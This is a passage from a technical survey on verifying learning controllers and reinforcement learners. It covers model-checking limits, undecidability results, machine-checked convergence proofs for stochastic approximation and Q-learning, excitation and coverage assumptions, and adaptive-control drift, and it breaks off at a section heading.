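Each added component multiplies the number of states. Ten independent copies of the threshold learner have 64¹⁰ states, about 10¹⁸, and a Q-learning table with 300 entries of 16 bits each has 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible contents. Many checkers use formulas that each describe a large set of states, which helps with some systems. But *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (2023) reports that the efficiency of IC3, a well-known method of this kind, falls rapidly as numbers use more bits.

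A checker can explore every value of a real-valued parameter only if the model limits it to finitely many values. One way to do this is to round the parameter, but rounding can make a true property false or a false one true. For example, suppose the averaging learner has α = 0.1, every reading is exactly 10, and the model rounds θ to a whole number after each update. Starting from 0, θ rises to 6 and stays there, because the next update gives 6.4, which rounds back to 6. The checker would correctly report that the rounded θ becomes constant and never enters the band from 9 to 11. Without rounding, θ enters the band and stays in it, but never becomes constant. A proof about the rounded model therefore applies only to a learner that rounds in the same way.

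A safer option, which Sadraddini and Belta use, is to divide the range into cells and add a transition from one cell to another whenever some point in the first can move to some point in the second. Every real trace then has a counterpart in the model, so a proof of ◇□P for the model also holds for the learner. But the model may contain false loops, which no real trace can follow forever. With cells of width 1, the exact learner can move from 5 to 5.5, so the cell from 5 to 6 has a transition to itself. The checker would report that θ might stay in that cell forever, although every real trace leaves within a few steps. For this learner, cells of width 0.1 remove all false loops outside the band but require ten times as many states.

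Some deployed learners do round coarsely. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) studies language models that are trained with precise weights but answer using a copy in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappear in the copy. On a set of logic puzzles, the copy barely changed for about 20 steps and its accuracy rose only from 12% to 22%, compared with 79% under an unbiased rounding method. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes the same stalling in running averages, which use the same formula as the averaging learner.

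*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) avoids the systematic loss by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. But if a precise weight settles between two values that the format can represent, its rounded copy almost surely keeps flipping between them instead of settling.

### Limiting the time instead

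Other tools keep the real numbers but examine only a limited period. In *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library*, Song, Li and colleagues (2023) checked an adaptive controller for a quadrotor drone modelled with 18 state variables. They added the drone's mass to the state as an uncertain quantity that varies over time within known limits. Their tool, Verse, runs a simulator and estimates a region that contains every position the drone could reach in the chosen period. Tracking remained reasonably good with control delays of up to 60 milliseconds and worsened gradually beyond that. Verse's guarantee is probabilistic because it estimates the simulator's sensitivity from sample runs. Checking a limited period also cannot prove ◇□P without a further argument.

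In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) try to cover all later time as well. Their agents are neural networks with fixed weights and a memory that changes at every step. An online learner fits the same framework if its parameters are treated as memory and its update is piecewise linear, as the averaging learner's is. Most rules for training neural networks multiply weights by data, so they would first need a piecewise-linear approximation.

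The paper shows that an algorithm can decide any property that has a time limit, but that no algorithm can decide all properties without one. This is because a recurrent network with exact real numbers can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. An algorithm that could always decide whether the network's output ever exceeds a given value would therefore solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. The paper offers three partial procedures, each of which may end without an answer.

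| Procedure | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Follow all traces for n steps | ◇P holds, or □P fails |
| Search for a loop | ◇P fails |
| Search for a set of states that the system never leaves | □P holds, or ◇P fails |

Together they can sometimes prove ◇□P, by finding a set inside P that the system cannot leave once inside and showing that every trace enters it within n steps. For the averaging learner with bounded noise, the band of 1.1 around the target is such a set. Loop search is weaker here than in a finite system, because a real-valued trace can violate a property without repeating a state, for example by growing forever.

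They proved that one network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of four checks exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds. They also tested time-limited versions of ◇□P and □◇P for up to four agents, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They report that the limited ◇□P held and the limited □◇P failed. Under their definitions, the first implies the second, so the formulas or the results must contain an error.

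### What undecidability rules out

Questions about a learning rule's long-run behaviour can be undecidable. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) studies replicator dynamics, a rule under which a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below average. The paper constructs a game in which this rule can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting point and every target region, whether the learner ever enters the region. The proof needs continuous time and exact real numbers, and the paper leaves the question open for the discrete-time version of the rule.

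Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a much broader argument about programs that rewrite themselves. A modification rule is any computable function that turns one program into another. The main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, if a rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

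This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem includes programs whose present safety is unknown, whereas a certifier would start from one already known to be safe. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a program that answers only for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, and this can be predicted without a search. Under some other modification rules, however, it is undecidable whether a program known to be safe will stay safe.

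The theorem is too general to reveal much about any particular learner. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any single finite system. For example, a model checker can prove in advance that the alarm's threshold always stays between 0 and 7, even though the threshold may keep changing forever. The theorem also does not apply to a rule that never makes a safe program unsafe, such as one that accepts a change only with a proof that the change preserves safety. Such a rule would have to reject some harmless changes for lack of a proof.

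## Convergence theorems for noisy learning rules and their machine-checked proofs

With a constant step size, the averaging learner never settles when its readings have independent normal noise, because a new reading moves θ as much after a million updates as one did at the start. If the step size shrinks, later readings move θ less and the noise can average out. Stochastic approximation, the branch of statistics that studies such rules, has theorems on how fast the step sizes may shrink. Since 2022, researchers have proved several of these theorems with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

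### How fast the step sizes may shrink

Let αₜ be the step size of update t. The standard requirements, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951, are:

- α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞
- α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … is finite

If the step sizes have a finite sum, θ may stop short of its target, as it did with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …. Requiring the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum limits the effect of noise. Noise w in reading t moves θ by αₜw. If w has variance σ², this movement has variance αₜ²σ², so the total variance over all time is finite.

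A guarantee that covers all noise of bounded variance needs the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. Suppose instead that αₜ = 1/√t, whose squares 1/t have an infinite sum. Let the noise in reading t be √t or −√t, each with probability 1/(2t), and 0 otherwise, independently of the past. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, but whenever it isn't 0 it moves θ by one unit. The chance of at least one such jump between updates 1001 and 2000 is ½, and it is the same for every later doubling, so almost surely the jumps never stop. The same happens for any step sizes up to 1 whose squares have an infinite sum, if the noise is ±1/αₜ with total probability αₜ² and 0 otherwise.

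When the noise is milder, the step sizes can shrink more slowly. Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, remark that slower schedules sometimes converge too and are faster in practice. With normal noise, the rule converges with steps of 1/√t. But steps that tend to zero don't guarantee convergence. If the normal noise has variance 1 and the steps are 1/log t, the absolute error almost surely exceeds every bound below 1 infinitely often.

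| Step size αₜ | Sum | Sum of squares | Averaging learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | never settles in normal noise |
| 1/√t | infinite | infinite | converges to μ in normal noise, but not in all noise of bounded variance |
| 1/t^0.8 | infinite | 2.29 | converges to μ |
| 1/t | infinite | 1.64 | converges to μ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | 0.08 | converges, but usually to a wrong value |

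### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Many convergence proofs use a theorem that Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. *Bayesian Quantile Estimation and Regression with Martingale Posteriors* (2024) gives its general form. Let Vₜ, Bₜ, Cₜ and Dₜ be random quantities that are never negative and depend only on what has happened up to step t. Suppose that at every step

E[Vₜ₊₁ | history up to t] ≤ (1 + Bₜ)Vₜ + Cₜ − Dₜ

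where the left side is the expected next value of V given the history. If the sums of Bₜ and Cₜ over all t are almost surely finite, then almost surely Vₜ converges to a finite limit and the sum of Dₜ is finite.

On average, V falls by Dₜ, apart from growth by a proportion Bₜ and an added amount Cₜ. If this growth is limited in total, V settles, and because V cannot go below 0, the Dₜ also have a finite sum. When B and C are 0, V is a supermartingale. The earlier proof rules for persistence required V to fall by at least a fixed amount or proportion at each step outside the target band. A learner with shrinking steps cannot meet this requirement, because its later updates barely move it, but here Dₜ may shrink too.

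We now apply the theorem to the averaging learner with step size 1/(t + 1). Its value after t readings, θₜ, is their average, so the readings 12, 9 and 10 give 12, 10.5 and 10.33. We assume that the noise w in each reading has mean 0 whatever happened before, and variance at most σ².

1. Write α for 1/(t + 1). The error eₜ = θₜ − μ follows the rule eₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)eₜ + αw.
2. Let Vₜ = eₜ². Squaring the rule and averaging over w removes the cross term, because w has mean 0. The expected next V is therefore at most (1 − α)²Vₜ + α²σ².
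3. Since α is at most 1, (1 − α)² is at most 1 − α. The theorem's inequality therefore holds with Bₜ = 0, Cₜ = σ²/(t + 1)² and Dₜ = Vₜ/(t + 1).
4. The sum of Cₜ is σ²π²/6, which is finite because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. So Vₜ almost surely converges to some limit L, and the sum of Vₜ/(t + 1) is finite.
5. If L were positive, Vₜ would eventually stay above L/2. The sum of Vₜ/(t + 1) would then be infinite, because the step sizes have an infinite sum. So L = 0, and θ converges to μ.

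This proves that ◇□(|θ − μ| ≤ ε) holds almost surely for every ε > 0. The result is a version of the strong law of large numbers when the readings are independent and have a common distribution.

The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes. For example, a quantity V that stays at 1 for a million steps and then drops to 0 satisfies its conditions. *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026) gives a quantitative version that bounds how much such a quantity can fluctuate.

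For a specific learner, a companion inequality can give a time after which the estimate will probably stay near its limit. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) gives a form that, when Bₜ = 0, bounds the chance that V reaches a level a at step m or later by Vₘ plus the expected sum of the later Cₜ, all divided by a. Suppose each reading is 8 or 12 with equal chance, so σ² = 4. After m readings, Vₘ is 4/m on average and the later Cₜ add up to at most 4/m, so the chance that θ is outside the band from 9 to 11 at any point from then on is at most 8/m. From the 800th reading on, θ therefore stays in the band with probability at least 99%. With a constant step size of ½, it almost surely leaves infinitely often. The bound of 800 uses only the variance. Because these readings are never more than 2 from the mean, a sharper inequality lowers it to 43.

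### Dvoretzky's theorem in Coq and Isabelle

In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky proved that a learning rule's estimate θ almost surely converges to the target θ* under certain conditions, even if the rule uses the whole history. Each new θ must be the sum of T, which depends only on the history, and noise with mean 0 given that history. The noise must have a finite total variance. The distance from T to θ* must be at most the larger of aₜ and (1 + bₜ)|θ − θ*| − cₜ, where aₜ tends to zero, the bₜ have a finite sum and the cₜ have an infinite one. So before noise is added, the rule moves any θ outside a shrinking zone around the target inwards by at least cₜ, apart from a small outward error.

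Vajjha and colleagues proved this theorem for a single real-valued parameter in the proof assistant Coq, and had to build a library of probability theory to do so. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, proved the same result in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Both followed a short published proof by Derman and Sacks, which omits more than it appears to. For example, it takes for granted that the sum of the noise terms converges. Chevallier found a textbook proof of this only for independent noise and had to extend it to noise that depends on the past.

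A proof assistant guarantees that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are the intended ones. The assumptions of the Isabelle theorem, as printed in the thesis, unintentionally limit it to learners without noise. One assumption requires the noise at step n to be a function of the history up to step n, and another requires its average given that history to be 0. A quantity determined by the history equals its own average given that history, so the noise must almost surely be 0. The Coq version avoids this by letting the noise become known one step later.

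### The convergence theorem for Q-learning

Chevallier hoped to derive the convergence of Q-learning from Dvoretzky's theorem but stopped short of it. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gave the first machine-checked proof, using the proof assistant Lean 4 and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. It assumes the following:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
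- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and never change.
- The reward is a fixed function of the state and action.
- The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.
- The learner chooses its actions with a fixed behaviour policy, so the probability of each action in each state never changes.
- The resulting sequence of state–action pairs is irreducible, meaning that every pair can eventually lead to every other.
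- The sequence is also aperiodic, meaning that the possible times between visits to a pair have no common divisor greater than 1.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν for every entry, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

Then almost surely every entry converges to its true value. The learner can find these values while following a much worse policy, as long as it keeps trying every action.

Zhang proved a similar theorem for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward a fixed policy will bring. It describes each state s by a list of features x(s) and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum, x(s)·w. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the rule is

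next w = w + α(r + γ·x(s′)·w − x(s)·w)x(s)

With a single feature, suppose x(s) = 1, x(s′) = 2, w = 1, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = ½. The target is 1 + 0.9·2 = 2.8 and the current estimate is 1, so w rises to 1.9. The theorem requires an irreducible and aperiodic chain of states, the same step sizes, and that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The weights w then almost surely converge to the solution of a set of linear equations. With few features, the estimates may still differ from the true values.

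### How the proof works

Q-learning has a single correct table because its targets form a contraction. If two tables differ by at most 1 in every entry, their largest entries for any state also differ by at most 1, so the expected targets r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) differ by at most γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one table equals its own expected targets, and repeatedly replacing a table with its targets converges to it. Q-learning carries out a noisy version of this replacement, one entry at a time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) builds much of the field's theory on contractions like this one.

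However, the noise is not independent. A car in fifth gear will probably be in fifth gear at the next step too, so the expected value of the next piece of data, given the history, differs from its long-run average. Zhang follows a technique by Qian and colleagues that groups the updates into ever longer blocks. Over a long block, the learner visits each pair in nearly its long-run proportion. If the step sizes in a block add up to β, the block's noise splits into a part with mean 0, of size about β, and a remainder of size about β².

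The largest error in the table is not a smooth function, so the proof uses V = ½(Σ|error|^p)^(2/p), summed over all entries. When p is large, V is close to half the squared largest error. For a table of 300 equally visited entries with γ = 0.9, p must exceed about 17,000. The expected value of V after a block is then at most (1 − cβ)V + Cβ² for some positive constants c and C. A special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem shows that V tends to zero at the block boundaries, and a further argument covers the steps in between.

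The blocks work only if ν is above 2/3, a limit Zhang calls an artefact of the proof technique. If the samples are independent, any step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions work.

Older convergence proofs for Q-learning avoid some of these difficulties by giving each entry its own step size, which depends on how often the learner has visited that entry. Practitioners rarely do this. With a common step size, one must prove that the steps taken at each entry have an infinite sum. If the step size is 1/t but the learner visits an entry only at times 1, 4, 9, 16, …, that entry's steps add up to about 1.64. In Zhang's theorem this almost surely doesn't happen, because the finite irreducible chain visits every state-action pair a fixed positive fraction of the time in the long run.

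The automatic gearbox in the NASA report does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Its policy changes as the table changes, and its reward depends on the time taken, which is not part of its state. Engineers could add the elapsed time to the state, but they would need a different theorem for the changing policy. Proofs on paper allow the policy to change if each table entry has its own step size and every entry's steps almost surely meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. Zhang expects that extending the Lean proof to changing policies would need major revisions, because the learner's data would then depend on its current estimates.

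### Why check such proofs by machine?

Zhang began the project because published convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have contained serious errors. An erratum to a 2012 paper on actor-critic algorithms by Degris and colleagues withdraws a major result. In 2021 Wan and colleagues pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had only a pseudo-proof of their main result. The second edition of Borkar's standard textbook on stochastic approximation repairs a major gap in the first.

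Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, is another example. Massé and Ollivier (2020) recount in *Convergence of Online Adaptive and Recurrent Optimization Algorithms* that its inventors claimed in 2014 that it converges, but Reddi and colleagues showed in 2018 that it can diverge even on a finite set of examples visited in turn. Massé and Ollivier's convergence result requires Adam to average squared gradients over longer and longer periods.

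Machine checking also reveals smaller errors. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) used Lean to check a lemma from a standard textbook on system identification, which means estimating a model of a machine from its inputs and outputs. The lemma shows how to recover the noise from a measured disturbance, and its proof changes the order of summation in an infinite double sum. This is valid on every run if the noise is bounded, but if the noise is unbounded with finite variance, it can fail on some runs, which have total probability 0, so the lemma needed the words "almost surely".

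*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library that covers stability without noise. One of its theorems uses a continuous function V that is 0 exactly on a target set, is positive elsewhere, and never increases along any run. If the states with V below some positive level form a closed and bounded region, every run that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. The theorem applies to the machine whose gain k rises to a limit, with V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/2. It shows that x and k stay near 0 and k* if they start close enough to those values, but proving that k converges also requires the argument given earlier.

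The library also contains the small-gain theorem for two systems connected in a loop. If each system amplifies its input by at most a fixed factor, apart from an added constant, and the product of the two factors is below 1, the loop amplifies outside disturbances by only a bounded factor.

Both papers warn that users must still check the definitions and the statement of a theorem. Lean's conventions can be surprising. For instance, Lean defines y/0 as 0, so an estimator that divides by an input of 0 returns 0 without any error. A theorem that the estimate is correct must therefore assume that the input is not 0. Users should also look for unproved steps, since Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, though it issues a warning.

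Such proofs used to take a lot of human work. Zhang, who was new to Lean, needed three months part-time with help from language models. About 1,000 of the project's roughly 10,000 lines prove a single formula for an average given the past. In November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not have done the project with little human help. By September 2026, *ProofLoom* (2026) described a fully automated system of language-model agents that takes a published algorithm with its convergence proof and builds the Lean version, including any missing background theory. It covers stochastic optimisation, which uses the same kind of mathematics. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) presents an automated pipeline that produced 7,384 lines of Lean for a noise-free optimisation method, which Lean checked in 155 seconds. As proofs require less human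 work, the main human task may become checking that a theorem's statement expresses the intended claim.

### How long convergence takes

Zhang's theorem gives no convergence rate. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives one, with a pen-and-paper proof, for contractive rules, including Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy. If the step size is α/(n + 1)^η, with η strictly between ½ and 1, the squared error almost surely shrinks faster than 1/n^ζ for every ζ below 2η − 1. The best earlier result for this setting was by Qian and colleagues.

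| η | Limit on ζ, Qian and colleagues | Limit on ζ, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no result | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.8 |

If the squared error after n steps shrinks like 1/n^0.2, reducing the error itself tenfold takes 10 billion times as many steps, compared with about 2,200 times as many if it shrinks like 1/n^0.6.

Liu and colleagues obtain the improvement by handling dependent noise with a correction to V instead of grouping updates into blocks. The correction accounts for how the current state will bias later data. The corrected V is almost a supermartingale at every step, so the proof works for all η above ½.

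For η = 1, ζ must be below both 1 and 2(1 − κ)α. Here κ is the contraction factor of the average update, which measures how much of the error an average full step leaves. The constant α therefore matters a great deal. Take a table with one state and one action, a reward of 1 at every step, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the entry starts at 0. There is no noise, but the target contains the entry itself, so an update with step size a multiplies the error by only 1 − 0.1a. The time it takes to bring the error from 10 down to 1 depends strongly on the schedule:

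| Step size at update n = 0, 1, 2, … | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1/(n + 1) | about 5 billion |
| 1/(n + 2)^0.8 | about 5,900 |
| 0.1 | 230 |

In this example κ = 0.9, so α must be at least 5 to allow every ζ below 1. In the table with 300 equally visited entries, each entry changes on average once every 300 steps, so 1 − κ is 0.1/300 and α must be at least 1,500. A learner with steps of 1/(n + 1) satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions but could converge too slowly to be useful within the car's lifetime.

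These rates describe what eventually happens on almost every run, but they do not identify a step after which a given run stays within a given error. For that, engineers need bounds that hold with a stated probability, like the bound of 8/m for the averaging learner. Qian and colleagues have such bounds for this setting, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether their method can provide them. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies rates that hold at all times at once for a related class of rules, and comes with a Lean formalisation.

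### From the theorem to the running system

The Lean theorems are about sequences of exact real numbers. A programmer who updates the wrong table entry, or uses the reward from the previous step, has written a different rule, which the theorems don't cover. Generating the program from the definitions used in the proof can reduce this risk. Chevallier did this in another part of the thesis, using Isabelle to generate code for a function that helps train a neural network.

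Generated code still rounds its numbers, and rounding matters more as the steps shrink. Suppose the averaging learner uses steps of 1/(t + 1), its readings are 8 or 12, and it stores θ as an ordinary 32-bit number. Near 10, adjacent 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart. After about 4.2 million readings, each update is less than half this gap, so rounding cancels it and θ stops changing. At 1,000 readings per second, this happens after 70 minutes, when θ is typically within about 0.001 of the mean. In the 16-bit format bf16, the gap is 1/16, and θ stops changing after only about 64 readings, when its typical error is still about 0.25. In both cases θ stabilises, but the theorem's conclusion that it converges to μ fails.

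A larger gap is that the machine-checked theorems cover only tables and linear estimates, not neural networks. For recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, Massé and Ollivier prove on paper that several online training methods converge if the parameters start close enough to a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves, and the updates are small enough.

Their results also show that the Robbins–Monro conditions are neither always necessary nor always sufficient. For a learner that cycles through a finite set of examples, steps of 1/t^b can work for any 0 < b ≤ 1, because the errors largely cancel over each cycle. But when the data follow a pattern in time, the step sizes must also vary smoothly. Suppose the averaging learner's readings alternate between 8 and 12, starting with 8, and its step size is 1/t at odd times and 0 at even times. These step sizes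 satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions, but the learner learns only from the 8s, so θ converges to 8 instead of 10.

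## Assumptions about the data: excitation, coverage and disturbances

A learner with suitable step sizes can still miss the right value, as the averaging learner did when it updated only on readings of 8. Convergence proofs therefore also assume that the data are informative enough and free of certain disturbances. Van Wesel and Goodloe put assumptions about the data and assumptions about the algorithm in separate layers, but some assumptions concern both, because an online learner's actions influence the data it receives.

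### Persistent excitation

Suppose a machine's output is y = 3φ₁ + φ₂. The learner can measure the inputs φ = (φ₁, φ₂) and the output y, but it has to estimate the true parameters θ* = (3, 1). A gradient rule changes the estimate θ in proportion to the prediction error:

next θ = θ + α(y − θ·φ)φ

Here θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ is the predicted output. Let the input always be (1, 1), with α = ½ and θ starting at (0, 0). The first output is 4 and the first prediction is 0, so θ moves to (2, 2). The prediction is now 4, so the error is zero and θ stays at (2, 2).

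The parameter has stabilised in the strongest sense, but at the wrong value. Any pair that adds up to 4 predicts equally well while the input is (1, 1), so monitoring prediction errors would not reveal the mistake until a different input arrived. For (1, −1), the output is 2 but the learner predicts 0. If that input arrives, the next update moves θ from (2, 2) to the correct value, (3, 1).

Persistent excitation is the condition that inputs keep varying enough, in every direction, to reveal the true parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, define it for a bounded input φ(t) by requiring numbers T > 0 and c > 0 such that, at every time t from some starting time on,

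∫ₜᵗ⁺ᵀ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ cI

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for every direction v of length 1, the integral of (v·φ)² over any window of length T is at least c. The constant input (1, 1) fails because the integral is zero in the direction of (1, −1). In discrete time a sum replaces the integral. Inputs that alternate between (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy the condition, since any two successive steps add up to 2I.

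Let e = θ − θ* be the estimation error and V = |e|²/2. In continuous time the gradient rule is θ′ = −(φ·e)φ, which gives V′ = −(φ·e)². V therefore never increases, and the estimate stays bounded whatever the inputs are. But V stops falling when e is perpendicular to φ, as it is at (2, 2), where e = (−1, 1). The proof needs persistent excitation to ensure that V falls by at least a fixed proportion in every window, so that the error tends to zero exponentially.

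Annaswamy and Fradkov call the condition necessary and sufficient for learning. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, say that it is sufficient but not necessary for the error to vanish. The one-parameter case e′ = −φ²e supports them. If φ² = 1/t from t = 1 on, no single c satisfies the condition on every window, yet the error still vanishes, though it shrinks like 1/t rather than exponentially. If φ² = 1/t², the error never falls below about 37% of its starting value. Fading inputs thus have much the same effect as step sizes that shrink too fast.

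Good control can remove the excitation. Suppose a learner estimates a and b in a machine whose next x is ax + bu, using the data φ = (x, u). Once its gain k stops changing, u = −kx, so φ is always a multiple of (1, −k), and the learner can determine only a − bk from the data. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum's work on dual control around 1960, which showed that a controller must both probe the machine and act cautiously. Designers often probe the machine through the reference signal it has to follow, but they may not need to probe if they only want good control. For example, the adaptive gain k analysed earlier brought the deviation x to zero without identifying the machine's growth rate.

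When the data excite only some directions, the learner can still estimate the parameters correctly along those directions. Cao and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies which directions the data cover while it runs and, without noise, converges exponentially in them. For the constant input (1, 1), it could establish that θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 but not the value of θ₁ − θ₂. They also connect several learners whose data cover different directions. Each learner uses its own data in the directions they cover and moves towards its neighbours' estimates in the others. If one learner receives only (1, 1) and another only (1, −1), both can then find θ = (3, 1).

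### Coverage

For Q-learning with a table, the corresponding assumption is coverage, which says that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each state s and action a, this is a recurrence property:

□◇(the state is s and the learner takes action a)

*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) lists coverage among the conditions for Q-learning to converge. The proof needs coverage because a Q-table entry changes only when the learner tries its action, so any error left after the last try is permanent.

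A greedy learner has one state and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 2. The learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing B in a tie. With probability ½, B's first reward is 0, and the learner then takes A forever. Even if B's first reward is 4, later zeros can pull its average below 1, and the learner then also switches to A for good. Overall, it settles on A, the worse action, with probability 54%. When this happens, its estimates stop changing and its estimate for A is exactly right.

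If the learner instead takes a random action with a fixed probability ε, coverage holds almost surely in the same environment. The estimates converge, but the actions never settle completely. Letting ε shrink like 1/t makes the estimates converge and the actions settle here, because the probabilities of trying B still sum to infinity while random actions become rare.

This schedule can fail when there are several states. If the learner can reach some state only through two random choices in a row, the chance of getting there at step t is about 1/t², which has a finite sum, so the visits almost surely stop. A safer choice is ε = 1/n, where n counts the visits to the current state. The learner then tries every action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often, so it also visits every state reachable from there infinitely often. The only assumption needed about the environment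 is that every state is reachable from every other. That the learner tries every action infinitely often in every state can then be proved from its exploration rule.

A safety filter that blocks some actions also breaks coverage for their entries. The learner should exclude these entries from the maximum in its targets, because otherwise errors that it can never correct would spread to the other entries.

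Controllers with real-valued parameters can get stuck in the same way. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a 1985 result by Becker and colleagues in which an adaptive controller's estimates converge to false values with positive probability. Campi and Kumar later added a bias towards parameter values for which the predicted control cost is low. This bias makes the controller test those values, much as a high initial estimate would make the greedy learner try B again.

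### A disturbance that makes the gain drift

The proof that the adaptive gain k converges assumed that nothing else acts on the machine. Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind. With u = −kx, the equation x′ = ax + u + d gives

- x′ = (a − k)x + d
- k′ = x²

If d is not zero, the gain k never stabilises. If k converged, the integral of x² would be finite and x would tend to zero, as before. But when x is near zero, x′ is near d, which pushes x away again. So k cannot converge, and since it never falls, it must grow without bound.

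Once k is well above a, the deviation x stays close to d/(k − a), the value at which x′ = 0. Then k′ is about d²/(k − a)², so (k − a)³ changes at a rate of 3(k − a)²k′ ≈ 3d² and grows roughly as 3d²t. With a = 1 and d = 0.1, the gain is about 4 after 1,000 time units and 32 after a million.

A disturbance that averages zero can cause the same drift. In the averaging learner, positive and negative noise cancel over time, but here x² is never negative, so deviations in either direction raise k.

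In this idealised machine the drift does no harm, and x even shrinks as k rises. Real machines respond with a delay, which makes a high gain dangerous. The discrete-time version from earlier shows the effect:

- next x = (1.2 − k)x + 0.1
- next k = k + 0.1x²

If x starts at 1 and k at 0, the deviation falls to about 0.05 over about 2,500 steps, while k slowly rises to 2.2. Above 2.2, the factor 1.2 − k is below −1, so any deviation from the balance point changes sign and grows at every step. Larger deviations raise k faster, and k never falls, so the machine does not recover. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe such slow instability as a new phenomenon, not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

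### Rohrs's examples

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that a family of published adaptive controllers was vulnerable to drift. The controllers' stability proofs assumed that the designer knew certain features of the machine's structure exactly. In the simulations, the designer's model was y′ = −y + 2u, but the simulated machine also had a fast component that delayed its response to rapid changes.

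| Reference signal | Disturbance of the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | instability |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, a gain drifts, then instability |
| 0 | 3 | output settles with an error for a long time, then instability |

At a frequency of 16.1, the delay shifts the response by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the error. The learning rule keeps raising the gain at that frequency until the loop becomes unstable.

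The other mechanism works at any frequency. The rule changes each parameter at a rate equal to a measured signal times the error, and a disturbance of the output affects both. If the signal and the error contain sine waves of the same frequency, with amplitudes p and q and a phase difference ψ, the product of these waves averages ½pq·cos ψ. The parameter then drifts at that average rate until the controller fails.

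Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. The formula 3d²t implies a similar law, because halving d quadruples the time the gain takes to reach a given level. A smaller disturbance therefore delays instability but does not prevent it.

They concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. They had proved that parts of the learning rule can amplify signals without limit, but their argument that this leads to instability was partly heuristic and relied on simulations. They also chose a large reference signal in the first example to make the failure appear in a reasonable time. Still, disturbances and unmodelled fast dynamics are both common, so the examples refuted any claim that the original proofs covered real machines. *Failures of Adaptive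 Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) later described the case as one of several failures that can be explained and remedied.

### Bursting

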